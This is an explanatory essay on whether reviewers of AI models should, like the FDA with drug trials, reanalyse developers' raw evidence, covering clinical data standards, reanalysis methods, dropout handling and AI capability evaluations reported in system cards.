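# Should Regulators Reanalyse Raw Evidence Instead of Relying on Developers' Summaries?

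## What a reviewer can be given, and three ways to check it

Companies that want to sell a risky product usually run the safety tests themselves. A drug company runs trials of its own medicine, analyses them and sends the results to a regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A company that builds artificial intelligence (AI) models tests a major new model for dangerous abilities and publishes the results in a report called a system card. In both cases the company is the developer, though drug regulators call it the sponsor. The reviewer is the regulator, government institute or outside evaluator that checks the developer's claims and decides how far to believe them.

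The reviewer can rely only on the developer's tables and conclusions. It can also request the underlying records and redo the analysis, as the FDA routinely does for drugs, or run its own tests. Whether reviewers of AI models should copy the FDA depends on how many problems each approach catches and how much it costs.

### Two claims and what lies beneath them

A developer might claim that "the drug lowers the death rate" or that "the model does not give significant help with a dangerous task". Each claim is one short sentence at the end of a long chain of work.

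| Link | Drug trial | AI test |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | A patient dies, survives or stops attending | The model attempts a task |
| Record | The patient's case report form | The transcript: prompts, model outputs, tool calls and their results |
| Derived dataset | Treatment group and survival time for each patient | A score for each attempt |
| Statistic | The ratio of the two death rates | An average score, set against a threshold |
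| Conclusion | "The drug lowers the death rate" | "The model does not give significant help" |

Suppose a company gives its heart drug to 1,000 patients and a placebo, a dummy pill, to another 1,000. After a year, 80 patients on the drug and 110 on the placebo have died. The death rates are 8% and 11%, a ratio of 0.73, and the company announces that its drug cuts deaths by 27%.

Many people made decisions before that number existed. The Institute of Medicine's *Sharing Clinical Trial Data* (2015), a report from a US advisory body, describes the steps from clinic to journal. Clinical staff enter observations on case report forms, and some observations need interpretation. For example, someone reads the X-ray, and a committee may rule on whether a death was cardiac. Data managers clean the database by looking for incomplete or inconsistent entries. Statisticians calculate new variables from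 existing ones, lock the dataset so that nobody can alter it, and then run the analysis.

Any of these steps can change the result. The company had to decide whether to count all deaths or only deaths from heart disease, and whether a patient who never took the pills belongs in the drug group. It also had to decide how to treat patients who stopped attending. Suppose 40 people on the drug and 10 on the placebo did so, and nobody knows whether they are alive. If the company assumes they all lived, the ratio stays at 0.73. If it leaves them out, the ratio is 0.75. If it assumes they all died, each group has 120 deaths and the drug shows no benefit. Few people would call that last assumption the most likely, but a reviewer who receives only "8% against 11%" cannot test it or a milder one.

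A real example of the AI claim comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Sonnet 5. The company judged that the model gives only "limited" uplift, meaning extra help, to people who could not otherwise develop novel chemical or biological weapons. It was less sure about people who already have the expertise. Part of the evidence came from a task in modelling and designing RNA sequences, which Anthropic ran with the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics. The model had eight attempts, each with two hours of tool use and a million tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. Anthropic tested several snapshots of the model from different points in training, along with a version that had no safeguards, and reported the highest score for each test. It treated a result as notable if the model's average beat three quarters of the 57 people to whom Dyno had given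 the same task. Claude Sonnet 5 passed that threshold for predicting how sequences would behave, but not for designing new ones.

Someone then had to summarise that mixed result and others as "limited". Anthropic ran no trials with human participants for this model, reasoning that it did not advance the frontier. The company judged the model comparable to an earlier one, Claude Opus 4.8, and repeated its conclusion about that model.

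Some of these choices are cautious: removing the safeguards and reporting the highest score both make a model look more dangerous. Anthropic disclosed the choices, but disclosure does not show how much they affected the results. In a separate set of virology tests, which concern known weapons rather than novel ones, Anthropic treated scores above 0.80 as notable, and the model scored 0.79 on one task. Anthropic explained that the model had skipped small steps that the marking scheme rewards, and that limits on outside databases had blocked three subtasks. It did not think the differences meaningful for the risk. Readers of the system card have to rely on that judgement, but a reviewer with the transcripts could drop the blocked subtasks, or mark the skipped steps more leniently, and recalculate the score.

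### Reanalysis, rerun and independent test

A summary presents the developer's results as tables, figures and conclusions, without the records behind them. A reviewer who accepts a summary checks only whether the conclusions follow from the tables.

Raw evidence is the records themselves, in enough detail that someone else could recompute the summary. For drugs, this means patient-level data, with one set of records per participant. The European Medicines Agency, the EU's drug regulator, defined raw data in its *Information about the raw data proof-of-concept pilot for industry* (2022) as individual patient data in a structured electronic format, ready for re-analysis. It contrasted them with the summaries and study reports on which its assessors mainly relied, which do not let anyone break down the totals. For AI tests, *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed scheme for reporting evaluations,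 calls for model outputs and result files, or an explanation of what access is available instead.

The Institute of Medicine reserves the word "raw" for the original observations, such as the scan itself, and treats the cleaned and locked dataset as a later product. A reviewer who starts from the locked dataset can redo the statistics and still miss a mistake made in preparing the data. How much a reanalysis can check therefore depends on how far back toward the original observations the developer's records go.

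Reanalysis means recomputing or reinterpreting results from the developer's existing records. It checks the steps that come after those records but takes the observations on trust. A rerun means carrying out the developer's own test again to produce new records. It checks whether the same procedure yields the same observations, but any flaw in the procedure remains. An independent test is one that the reviewer designs and runs. It checks the developer's conclusion separately, but may not show which step in the developer's work was weak. Rerunning a drug trial would mean recruiting patients again, whereas an AI test is mostly software, so anyone with access to the model could at least conceivably rerun it.

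Scientists make much the same distinction using different terms. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) calls a result reproducible if the same data and code give consistent results, and replicable if studies that each gather their own data agree. Reanalysis concerns reproducibility, while reruns and independent tests concern replicability. *Supporting reanalysis and reuse of clinical trial data* (Burgwinkel, Chiam and colleagues, 2026) adds a third term, calling a conclusion robust if it survives reasonable changes of method. It uses "reanalysis" for both repeating the original steps and trying different ones. A reviewer will often want both, since a calculation can be free of mistakes and still depend on one debatable choice.

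### Why not take the summary on trust?

The obvious reason to check a developer's summary is that the developer gains from a favourable answer and knows more than the reviewer does. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes this conflict of interest at AI companies, which compete on capability and speed while deciding when their own systems are too risky to release. Their safety staff can come under pressure to sign off early, and outsiders rarely learn the precise conditions of a test or whether the company softened or withheld an unfavourable finding. Brundage and colleagues are arguing for a new profession of AI auditors, so they have reason to stress the problem, but a drug company is in the same position when it reports on its own medicine.

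Regulators have reason to reanalyse data even when they trust the developer, because honest analysts can reach different answers from the same data. For *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), researchers had at least five analysts independently reanalyse one claim from each of 100 published studies. Only 34% of the reanalyses matched the original result within a narrow margin, though 74% reached the same conclusion. Most of the rest found no effect or were inconclusive, and only 2% pointed the opposite way. A drug trial with a detailed plan should leave analysts less room to differ than these social and behavioural studies did.

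*Marital status and risk of cardiovascular disease*, another study in which several analysts worked on one question, lists reasons for such differences in earlier exercises. Some analysts had read the research question differently, and others had used different software or different corrections for multiple tests. Local habit may also matter, since the only two analysts in the study who chose a particular type of regression worked at the same institute. None of the study's analysts had picked the topic, and their chance of co-authorship did not depend on what they found.

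The two problems compound each other. If honest people could have produced several different numbers, a developer who can see them all has a reason to publish the most favourable one, and can do so without falsifying anything.

### The statistics a reviewer needs

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an AI safety trial that illustrates the few statistical ideas that matter here. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work on tasks that model making a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned about half to use the leading AI models of mid-2025 alongside the internet, and the others to use the internet without AI. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 in the other group.

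Dividing the AI group's success rate by the other group's gives 0.79, so the AI group did slightly worse. But there were only nine successes, and a little luck in either direction would have changed the ratio a lot. The 95% confidence interval, which expresses that uncertainty, runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If researchers repeated the trial many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true ratio. Loosely speaking, the data are consistent with AI cutting a novice's chance of success to about a quarter of what it would be without AI, and also with AI multiplying it by more than two and a half.

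A result is statistically significant if a difference at least that large would seldom arise by chance when there is no real effect. Researchers express "seldom" as a probability, the p-value, and by convention draw the line at 0.05. For the core tasks Hong and colleagues obtained 0.759, nowhere near the line. "No significant difference" is therefore an accurate summary of their main result. It is also easy to misread as "AI does not help", which an interval reaching up to 2.62 cannot establish. (The word is doing another job in "the model does not give significant help", where it means help large enough to matter.)

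Missing data are observations that the researchers planned to make but did not get. In this trial, 25 people left early or attended too few sessions. Hong and colleagues counted them in the main analysis as not having completed the work, and left them out of a second analysis. For one task, growing cells in culture, the p-value was 0.059 with all 153 participants and 0.025 with the 128 regular attenders. The result changed from not significant to significant, although the estimated benefit of AI rose only slightly (the ratio went from 1.25 to 1.28).

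The version that should count is the prespecified analysis, which researchers commit to before they can see which answer it gives. In drug trials, they write it into a statistical analysis plan. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Discussion Framework for Clinical Trial Data Sharing* (2014), they finalise this plan before the trial ends and before anyone learns who received which treatment. Hong and colleagues had registered completion of the core tasks as their main outcome, so the cell-culture figure remains a side finding whatever it shows. Prespecification matters because running more tests makes a chance finding more likely. Someone who runs 20 unrelated tests on a treatment that does nothing, with a significance threshold of 0.05, has a 64% chance of getting at least one "significant" result. This applies equally to a developer looking for good news and a reviewer looking for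 trouble.

### The case for raw evidence and the case against

The simplest argument for raw evidence is that people make mistakes that don't show up in any table. Burgwinkel and colleagues describe a trial of a self-management programme for chronic lung disease, published in 2018 with apparently significant benefits. A coding error had swapped the two groups, and the programme was in fact harmful. Tables with the groups swapped look normal. The investigators found the error when they analysed their data a second time, and the retraction came ten months after publication.

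Raw evidence would also let a reviewer try choices that the developer did not make, as with the missing heart patients above. Access to it might also deter errors. The Institute of Medicine suggests that researchers may be more thorough if they know that others will use their data. This is plausible but hard to measure, because nobody can count the errors that were avoided. The European Medicines Agency also hoped to save time, because assessors who can look something up in the data have fewer questions for the company.

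The first drawback of these checks is the labour they require. Burgwinkel and colleagues had five teams reproduce one published cancer trial. The work took several hundred person-hours, even with help from the original investigators, although the team members were doctoral students and the organisers expect experienced teams to need less. Patients may also have to wait for a drug that works while the checking is done. AI products have the added problem that they keep changing, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks.

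If many people search the same trial for side effects without allowing for the number of searches, some will raise false alarms by chance. The Institute of Medicine worried that such claims would lead to baseless lawsuits and put patients off treatments that help them, and that a later refutation in a journal might not undo the publicity. A regulator working in private poses less of this danger than many outside analysts, but its repeated searches can also produce false findings by chance.

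The last objection is that reanalysis takes up the time of skilled analysts. Scientists who ran a well-known randomised badger trial argued that requiring an independent repeat of statistical analyses before publication would be "a misuse of relatively scarce expertise". Burgwinkel and colleagues reasonably point out that a later reanalysis of that trial produced substantially different results. The objection still has some force, because a skilled analyst who is repeating old work is not designing a better test. The Institute of Medicine took a middle position and favoured sharing the cleaned dataset, with the original observations available on reasonable request. It thought that routinely sharing those observations would be too burdensome for most trials, and that the effort might do more good as quality control while the data were still being processed.

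Most of these are claims about how often something happens or how much it costs, so evidence can test them. The most important figure is how often reanalysis changes a conclusion, but it needs careful interpretation. A changed conclusion may mean that the developer made a mistake, or only that the reviewer made a different choice that is no better.

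## What drug companies must send the FDA

Reanalysis depends on what the developer submits, and US law requires drug companies to submit a great deal. Under the U.S. Code (2020), a company seeking approval for a new drug must provide "full reports of investigations" into whether the drug is safe and works. The FDA expanded that phrase into a detailed list in *Content and format of an NDA* (new drug application), part of the Code of Federal Regulations.

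### The legal minimum

The company must report every study of the drug that it sponsored and anything relevant it has learned from other sources. For controlled trials that it abandoned or never analysed in detail, it must send the trial plan and a brief account of the results. Without this rule, a company with five trials could send only the two that went well. In the FDA's *New Drug and Antibiotic Regulations Part 3*, part of the 1985 overhaul of these rules, officials admitted that they had accidentally left the requirement out of their proposal, and restored it.

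The application must also include "the data on each patient in each study" for controlled trials and for the earliest studies in humans. For other clinical studies, the company only has to tabulate the safety data. It can leave out tables that the FDA agrees in advance are irrelevant.

The company must also send the case report form itself for every patient who died during a study or left because of an adverse event, which means any medical problem during the trial, whatever its cause. This includes patients on the placebo, because a reviewer who saw only the deaths on the drug would have nothing to compare them with. The FDA can waive this requirement or ask for more forms. If a company takes longer than 30 days to answer such a request, the agency may extend the review, delaying any sales of the drug.

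The company also writes a summary, which is about as detailed as a medical journal article. A doctor who reads about the trial in a journal therefore sees roughly what an FDA reviewer would see if the company sent only the summary.

The FDA can also ask for samples of the drug, each large enough for its laboratories to run every quality test in the application three times. The agency can therefore repeat the company's chemical tests, but not its clinical trial.

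### The nine parts of the package

The material on a single trial comes in nine main parts.

| Part | What it contains | What a reviewer could not do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Case report forms | The clinic's entries for each patient | Check the datasets against those entries |
| SDTM datasets | The observations as collected, in standard tables | Derive the results in a different way |
| ADaM datasets | The values that the company analysed, including calculated and estimated ones | See which patients and values went into a result |
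| define.xml | A machine-readable dictionary of the datasets | Tell what a column means or how the company calculated it |
| Reviewer's guides | Notes on oddities in the data and on how the data relate to the report | Tell a known oddity from a mistake without asking |
| Analysis programs | The company's code | Find the exact step at which a recalculation departs from the company's |
| Protocol | The plan for running the trial | Judge whether the company ran the trial it had planned |
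| Statistical analysis plan | The analyses that the company committed to in advance | Separate planned analyses from later ones |
| Study report | The company's account of its methods and results | Know which claims to check |

SDTM stands for Study Data Tabulation Model and ADaM for Analysis Data Model. The Clinical Data Interchange Standards Consortium (CDISC), a non-profit, develops both. The FDA explains in its *Study Data Technical Conformance Guide* (2025) how it wants companies to use them.

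SDTM divides a trial's data into tables by topic, such as demographics, adverse events and laboratory tests. Some of its conventions affect choices that can change a result. If a patient never took the drug she was assigned, the demographics table gives her planned treatment and leaves her actual treatment blank. A reviewer can then count her in the drug group or leave her out. The FDA also prefers companies to list every scheduled visit, including missed ones, and to give the reason for each absence. Reviewers can start with these records when they are worried about patients who stopped attending.

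These tables are awkward to analyse directly. The adverse events table does not give each patient's treatment group, age or sex, so anyone comparing side effects between groups must first combine it with other tables. An ADaM dataset puts those details on the same row as the event. It can also contain values that nobody observed, such as an estimate used in place of a missing measurement. The FDA wants both kinds of dataset, and describes the ADaM datasets as critical for understanding, patient by patient, how the company produced the results in its report.

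Neither is much use without define.xml, the file that explains what each column means. The required file format limits column names to eight characters and their labels to 40, so tables have headings such as USUBJID and ITTFL. USUBJID identifies the patient, and ITTFL marks whether the patient belongs to the "intention-to-treat" population, usually everyone whom the company randomly assigned to a treatment. For a column that the company calculated, the reviewer also needs the rule used to calculate it. According to Certara's *The Dos and Don'ts of Define.xml* (2025), the FDA has called define.xml "arguably the most important part" of an electronic dataset submission. Certara advises drug companies on such submissions, so it may have an interest in stressing the file's importance, but the description is plausible.

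The FDA recommends, but does not require, two reviewer's guides for a clinical trial, one for the SDTM datasets and one for the ADaM analysis datasets. The ADaM guide deliberately repeats some information from the protocol, the statistical analysis plan and the study report so that a reviewer has one place to start.

Programs show details of an analysis that a written description can leave out. For example, a study report might describe a result as "adjusted for blood pressure at the start of the trial", but two competent statisticians could write different code from that description. If a reviewer's answer differs from the company's, the reviewer can check the code to see whether one of them made a mistake or they used different formulas.

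### One blood pressure reading

Suppose a company tests a blood pressure drug on 400 people, half of whom take a placebo. Patient 0417, who is taking the drug, comes in for her week-12 visit. The nurse measures her systolic pressure, the higher of the two numbers in a reading, and gets 146. That looks high, so he waits ten minutes, measures again and gets 138. He enters both numbers on the case report form.

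| Stage | What it contains about patient 0417 |
|---|---|
| Case report form | Week 12: 146, then 138 |
| SDTM vital signs dataset | Two rows: number 31, with the value 146, and number 32, with the value 138 |
| ADaM vital signs dataset | One row: week-12 value 142, starting value 152, change −10, treatment "drug", included in the main analysis "yes" |
| Results table | Average change at week 12 in the drug group: −9.6, from 200 patients |

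The company averaged one woman's two readings to get 142, subtracted her starting value of 152 to get a change of −10, and combined that change with those of 199 other people.

Traceability means that a reviewer can follow this path backward. She starts with the −9.6 and selects the ADaM rows for week 12 that belong to the drug group and are included in the main analysis. There should be 200 rows, with an average change of −9.6. If the average matches, the company did the final calculation correctly.

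She can then pick out patient 0417 and check where the 142 came from. The define.xml file gives the rule for calculating it, which is to average all readings at the visit. The ADaM dataset should also include enough SDTM information for her to find rows 31 and 32. The FDA asks companies to copy over, where practical, the SDTM columns they used in a calculation, and PHUSE, an association of people who work with clinical data, describes copying columns to make values traceable. An annotated blank form shows which box supplied each SDTM column.

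The reviewer can now question the rule. If the company had used only the last reading, patient 0417 would have improved by 14 points rather than 10. Her change alone would shift the group's average by only 0.02. But the rule applies to everyone, and if half the drug group had similar pairs of readings, the average would move from −9.6 to −11.6. The comparison with placebo would change only if the repeat readings differed between the two groups, for example because nurses repeated them more often in one. The reviewer can count the repeat readings in SDTM and check the statistical analysis plan to see whether the company chose its rule in advance. Someone with only the results table wouldn't know there were any repeat readings.

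A reviewer can trace a result back only so far. Patient 0417 did not die or drop out, so the company would not normally have sent her case report form, and the reviewer would have to ask for it. Behind the form there may be a clinic record that the company never sends. If the nurse had read 138 and typed 183, every later step could be traceable and still carry the error. The Code of Federal Regulations addresses this indirectly by requiring the company to list any trials in which it checked forms against patients' original records during monitoring. The FDA also inspects some clinics, which it chooses partly by using the dataset of protocol deviations (departures from the trial plan).

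### How the formats became compulsory

Companies must send data on every patient, but this does not guarantee that the data will be easy to analyse. The 1985 rules were written when submissions were on paper, and the current text still mentions binding folders that companies can get from the FDA. Companies later moved to electronic files, but for years some used the standard formats while others used their own.

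The change to a single set of standards was slow. Gaffney reported in *FDA Releases Draft Guidance on Standardizing Electronic Submission of Study Data* (2012) that the FDA had published draft guidance that February. In July 2012 Congress gave the FDA the power to make a format compulsory, but only from 24 months after the agency issued final guidance. The FDA revised its draft in February 2014 and announced the final version on 18 December 2014 in *Providing Regulatory Submissions in Electronic Format* (2014).

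The standards therefore became compulsory for studies that started after 17 December 2016, according to the FDA's archived web page *Study Data for Submission to CDER and CBER* (its centres for drugs and for biological products). Companies had another year for studies submitted with a request to test a drug on people, which comes before an application to sell it. The FDA counts a study as starting when the first person who goes on to enrol gives consent, so a company that began a long trial in 2015 could submit it years later in an older format. The first compulsory studies began nearly five years after the draft guidance, and the older trials took longer to pass through the system.

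FDA guidance is usually only advice, but the FDA's *Providing Regulatory Submissions in Electronic Format* (2021) explains that Congress authorised the agency to set binding rules for electronic submissions through guidance. A company can ask to use a different version of a standard, generally an older one that the FDA used to support, but not to be exempted from the standards altogether.

The FDA estimated that companies that had to switch would spend $350,000 to $1 million on hardware and software, $500,000 to $1 million on initial data work, and $100,000 to $250,000 on training. That adds up to between $950,000 and $2.25 million. The agency made these forecasts before the rule took effect and applied them only to "some" companies.

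Standard formats let the FDA read different companies' data with one set of tools. The current version of the FDA page on study data describes standard table templates, variable names and methods for common calculations, which allow reviewers to use analysis tools more consistently and spot areas of concern. If every company uses the same variable name for a patient's treatment group, a reviewer can write a program once and reuse it on the next company's data.

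With a standard dictionary of medical terms for adverse events, a reviewer can search for a particular kind of liver damage across products, even if the doctors in each trial described it differently. Each patient is also supposed to keep the same identifier across all the trials in an application, so that a reviewer can join the records of someone who takes part in a trial and then in its follow-up study.

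The standards also need frequent updates. The FDA has issued nearly 40 versions of its conformance guide since January 2014, most recently the *Study Data Technical Conformance Guide* (2026) in June. The agency gives companies at least one year's notice before requiring a new version of a standard, and at least two years' notice before requiring a new standard.

A file format is hard to replace once everyone has built tools around it. In 2025 the agency tested Dataset-JSON as a possible replacement for the format with the eight-character column names, but it kept the old format. For the test, companies sent data from five clinical and three nonclinical studies in the old format, in the new one, and converted from the new one back to the old. The agency reported in its *CBER-CDER Data Standards Program 2025 Annual Assessment* (2026) that the new format was not superior to the existing process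 and that adopting it too early could make reviewers less productive.

### What still goes wrong

In the year to September 2025 the FDA's drug centre received 429,879 submissions of all kinds, and only 0.5% of them were still on paper, according to the same FDA assessment. That figure does not measure the quality of the datasets in the electronic submissions.

The FDA conformance guide contains several complaints about the datasets companies submit. One is that companies commonly get the patient identifier wrong. A patient might be 417 in one dataset and 0417 in another, so software will treat her as two people and fail to match her blood pressure to her side effects. The FDA often has to ask for the data again.

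Companies also frequently mark an adverse event as serious without giving the reason, such as death, a hospital stay or permanent damage, even when clinic staff had recorded it on the form. The FDA calls this information critical to its safety review. Laboratory datasets are often too large for the agency to process. The remedy is to split them by type of test, because files split by patient or size are harder to use. The FDA describes these problems as common or frequent but gives no rates, so it is hard to tell how much of a reviewer's time they take up.

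The standards also lack a set way to record a committee's rulings on disputed events. The FDA asks companies to label these rulings clearly so that a reviewer does not mistake them for the clinic's original observations. ADaM is poorly suited to some analyses, such as those of several outcomes at once, so companies may need to send extra datasets. The agency recommends adopting SDTM before a trial begins, because converting the data afterwards can make it impossible to trace results back to the original observations.

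If the problems are serious enough, the FDA can refuse to file the application, which means it will not begin the review. Under its 2021 guidance, the agency will not file study data that arrive on paper or in a format it cannot process, unless an exemption or waiver applies. It may also refuse an application whose data do not meet the required standards.

In slides for the FDA's *eCTD Study Data Standards Webinar* (2016), officials told companies that the agency could refuse applications over formatting but did not want to, and that it would set up a separate process for rejecting submissions on technical grounds. The FDA now publishes the criteria for rejection and a worksheet that companies can use to check their files before submitting.

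Passing these checks shows that the files are in order, but the FDA warns companies not to judge whether their data are adequate by conformance to the standard alone. A dataset with its treatment groups swapped, as in the lung disease trial that Burgwinkel and colleagues describe, could still have the right columns and names and a valid entry in every cell.

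## How FDA reviewers redo a company's analysis

At the FDA, a team of specialists divides up the review of an application. The medical officer, a doctor, judges whether the drug's benefits outweigh its harms. The statistical reviewer judges whether the data support the company's claims. Statistical analysts do much of the programming, and inspectors visit some of the clinics that ran the trials. *Reviews Complete and Acceptable?*, an archived page from an FDA handbook, describes much of this work as an attempt to confirm the company's conclusion that the drug is safe and effective. It also describes reanalysing the company's data or extending its analyses as an expected part of a review.

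| Step | Who usually does it | Routine or optional |
|---|---|---|
| Check the quality of the data | Analysts, statistical reviewer and medical officer | Routine, but the depth varies |
| Reproduce the main result | Analysts and statistical reviewer | Routine |
| Change which patients count | Medical officer proposes, statistical reviewer calculates | Optional |
| Treat missing data differently | Statistical reviewer | Routine to consider, with extra calculations as needed |
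| Compare subgroups and clinics | Analysts and both reviewers | Routine for age, sex and race and for choosing clinics to inspect, otherwise optional |
| Question the company | Any reviewer, often with an analyst's draft | As needed |
| Write the review | Each reviewer | Always |

The steps overlap, and the FDA does not appear to publish how many hours each one takes. It aims to finish the whole review in ten months for a standard application and six months for a priority one. For a drug with a new active ingredient, that period begins after a 60-day check that the application is complete.

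Two applications for the arthritis painkiller celecoxib give an idea of how quickly FDA reviewers work. In the first, the manufacturer asked to change the safety warning on the label and sent a 24,295-page trial report. The FDA received the application on 14 June 2000, and the medical officer's assessment, Witter (2000), in *Medical Officer Review*, is dated 20 September, 14 weeks later. Six years later, the company applied to sell the drug for children with arthritis. Meaker's statistical review gave the FDA's deadline as 14 December 2006, just under six months after the date on the company's letter.

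Jay Siegel, then a senior FDA official, told a workshop reported in the Institute of Medicine's *FDA Regulatory Review* (1999) that medical and statistical reviewers frequently spent half or more of their time on an application assessing whether the data were valid. He used "valid" broadly, to include whether the clinics had followed the trial plan. The share may be different now, because he was speaking long before standard data formats became compulsory.

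### Checking the data and repeating the main result

Reviewers begin with the company's guides to its datasets, then look for inconsistencies in the data. Siegel described comparing clinics with one another, early patients with later ones, and the same figure in different tables. Comparing clinics would reveal one whose patients all improved by almost exactly the same amount. Reviewers also check whether the company enrolled the right patients, kept the treatment groups secret and carried out the analyses it had planned.

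Medical officers pay particular attention to outcomes that depend on someone's judgment. A death is easy to count, but its cause may be disputed, as may the cause of a side effect. Reviewers go through the records one patient at a time for deaths, serious side effects and patients who left the trial because of side effects.

Reviewers examine a trial more closely if it provides the main evidence for approval or if everyone knew who was taking the drug. Siegel also singled out trials meant to show that a new drug is about as good as an old one. Careless measurement tends to make two groups look more alike. That usually hurts a company trying to show that its drug beats a placebo, but it can produce the result the company wants when the trial is meant to show that two drugs are equivalent.

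After these checks, reviewers redo the calculation. *Experiences of CDER Statistical Analysts with NDA/BLA reviews*, a talk by Sun, an analyst at the FDA's drug centre, lists replicating the company's results among the analysts' regular tasks. One way is to run the company's own program on its analysis dataset, which shows whether the program produces the published number. Writing a new program from the written description can expose a mistake in the old one. Rebuilding the analysis dataset from the observations as collected goes further, because it also tests how the company turned those observations into outcomes.

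Sometimes a company leaves out a result. An FDA manager told the Institute of Medicine workshop about an application that omitted the results of some analyses required by the trial plan. FDA staff ran one themselves and got a statistically significant result that counted against the product. They also found that the summary figures in a key table came from a different analysis. The company could not adequately explain either problem. A reviewer could have noticed the missing results by checking the trial plan, but would have needed the data to produce them without relying on the company.

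### Changing who counts

Once the numbers match, reviewers can ask whether the company analysed the right patients. Companies sometimes drop people from the analysis who turn out not to have met the entry rules, or who took too little of the drug to test it fairly. A medical officer who disagrees with those decisions can draw up a different list of patients. If the new list changes the result, the medical officer usually passes the list to the statistical reviewer for a proper reanalysis.

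The standard comparison uses the intention-to-treat population, which includes every patient who was randomly assigned to a group. Random assignment makes the groups similar at the start, apart from chance, and removing patients later can undo that. If sicker patients are more likely to stop taking a drug because of side effects, an analysis that leaves out those who stopped will compare healthier patients on the drug with a mix of healthier and sicker patients on the placebo.

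### Patients who drop out

Dropouts raise the same difficulty, and nobody knows how they would have done if they had also stayed in the trial. Suppose a company gives an arthritis drug to 200 people and a placebo to another 200, and counts how many "respond", meaning their symptoms improve by a set amount. Fifty people on the drug drop out, and 100 of the remaining 150 respond. Twenty people on the placebo drop out, and 90 of the remaining 180 respond.

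The company reports response rates of 67% and 50%, with a p-value of about 0.002, which looks like strong evidence. The reviewer has the records of all 400 people and can try other assumptions about the 70 who left the trial.

| Assumption about the dropouts | Drug | Placebo | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 100 of 150 (67%) | 90 of 180 (50%) | 0.002 |
| Half of them would have responded | 125 of 200 (62.5%) | 100 of 200 (50%) | 0.01 |
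| None would have responded | 100 of 200 (50%) | 90 of 200 (45%) | 0.32 |
| Only those on the placebo would have responded | 100 of 200 (50%) | 110 of 200 (55%) | 0.32 |

The company's arithmetic is correct, as are the calculations in every row. But in the third row, the drug's 17-point advantage shrinks to 5 points and is no longer statistically significant. In the last row, which is deliberately extreme, the drug does worse than the placebo.

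A tipping-point analysis is more useful. It finds how pessimistic the assumption about dropouts must be before the drug's advantage is no longer statistically significant. Suppose half the placebo dropouts would have responded, as half the placebo patients who stayed did. The drug's advantage then remains significant only if at least 20 of the 50 dropouts in the drug group would have responded. Reviewers can discuss whether 20 out of 50 is believable, which a doctor can judge, instead of arguing about methods.

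The reasons people dropped out help reviewers decide how to count them. If 40 of the 50 stopped because the drug made them sick, it seems fair to count them as failures, since a drug people can't tolerate does them little good. Counting them as failures would be harsh if most had left because they moved house. Reviewers also check which method the company chose before it saw the results. A company that planned to count dropouts as failures and then reported only the people who finished would have a hard time defending the 67%.

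### Subgroups, clinics and inspections

Reviewers routinely check whether a drug works about equally well in men and women and in people of different ages and races. They can also run their own analyses when something looks odd. The review *Gliptins and Cardiovascular Outcomes* describes how the FDA did this for the diabetes drug saxagliptin. The FDA confirmed the main result, that heart attacks, strokes and deaths from heart disease were equally common on the drug and on placebo. But more patients on the drug than on placebo were hospitalised for heart failure, which the company had not planned to test as a separate outcome.

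The trial had also stopped following patients once they had a heart attack or another of the main events, so the count of heart failure cases increasingly left out the people at highest risk. FDA reviewers therefore combined heart failure with death, and found that patients on the drug had a 16% higher rate of heart failure admission or death from any cause (confidence interval 3% to 30%). Because the reviewers chose this analysis after seeing the data, it had a greater risk of a false alarm than a planned one. The FDA still took the result seriously and added a heart failure warning to the label in 2016.

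The FDA also compares clinics to decide where to send inspectors. Analysts work out which clinics contribute most to the result, usually because they treated the most patients, and inspectors compare the submitted data with the clinics' own records. This is the only step in which the FDA looks beyond the company's files. In the late 1990s, an inspection in the United States took 70 hours and cost $7,350 on average, while one abroad took 91 hours and cost $9,400. For 37 new drugs that the FDA approved in 1997, inspectors visited 180 American clinics, between 2 and 13 for each drug, and found serious violations at three. The FDA had not chosen the clinics at random, so these findings can't be used to estimate how common such violations were elsewhere.

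The same Institute of Medicine report describes a case in which the FDA combined reanalysis with inspection. After approving a new use for a cancer drug, the FDA learned that one of the 157 main clinics in the trial had falsified data. Removing that clinic did not change the conclusion, but other clinics might have falsified data too. FDA statisticians calculated that they would have to remove all 15 of the most influential clinics before the drug's benefit was no longer statistically significant. Inspectors then audited 41 clinics, concentrating on the 13 items of data that mattered most to the result. The benefit was still significant when the statisticians left out every clinic with any discrepancy. FDA officials considered the exercise far too demanding to repeat for every application.

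### Questions to the company and the written review

If reviewers cannot follow what the company did, they send an information request. Sun gives several reasons for these requests. Some companies do not explain how they calculated a variable, so the analysts must ask for the original data behind it. Others put every analysis into one enormous program, or send a program that depends on code they have not included. In one request, reviewers wanted to know how side effects varied with the average weekly dose. They asked the company for step-by-step instructions and simpler code that used only the datasets it had already submitted.

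These requests suggest that reviewers need the company's help as well as its data. The company understands its own files best, and a reviewer who couldn't ask questions would spend longer guessing.

Each reviewer then writes an assessment with a recommendation. A large application can have several assessments. Witter's review of celecoxib, for example, refers readers to separate FDA reviews of the drug's effects on the stomach and on the heart and kidneys. A division or office director reads the assessments, makes the decision and sends the company a letter explaining it. Reviewers may reach different conclusions, and the director may disagree with any of them.

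### Sulfinpyrazone and the excluded patients

The argument over sulfinpyrazone, sold as Anturane, was about which patients to include and how to classify their deaths. Its manufacturer, Ciba-Geigy, tested whether the gout drug could also protect people who had recently survived a heart attack. In 1980 the investigators reported that it had cut sudden deaths by about three quarters between the second and seventh months of treatment.

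Two FDA officials, Robert Temple and Gordon Pledger, explained the agency's objections that year in *The FDA's Critique of the Anturane Reinfarction Trial*. The company had randomly assigned 1,629 patients but left 71 of them out of its main analysis because they had not met the entry rules. Without them, 64 of 775 patients on the drug had died, compared with 85 of 783 on placebo, and the p-value was 0.07. Among the 71 excluded patients, 10 of the 38 on the drug had died and 4 of the 33 on placebo. With them included, the totals were 74 of 813 and 89 of 816, and the p-value rose to 0.20.

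Deaths from all causes did not differ significantly on either count, which made the claim about sudden death especially important. That claim depended on how the investigators had classified each death. FDA reviewers went through the individual cases and found the classification unreliable. When they changed it, the evidence for a specific effect on sudden death weakened. The agency did not approve the drug for heart patients.

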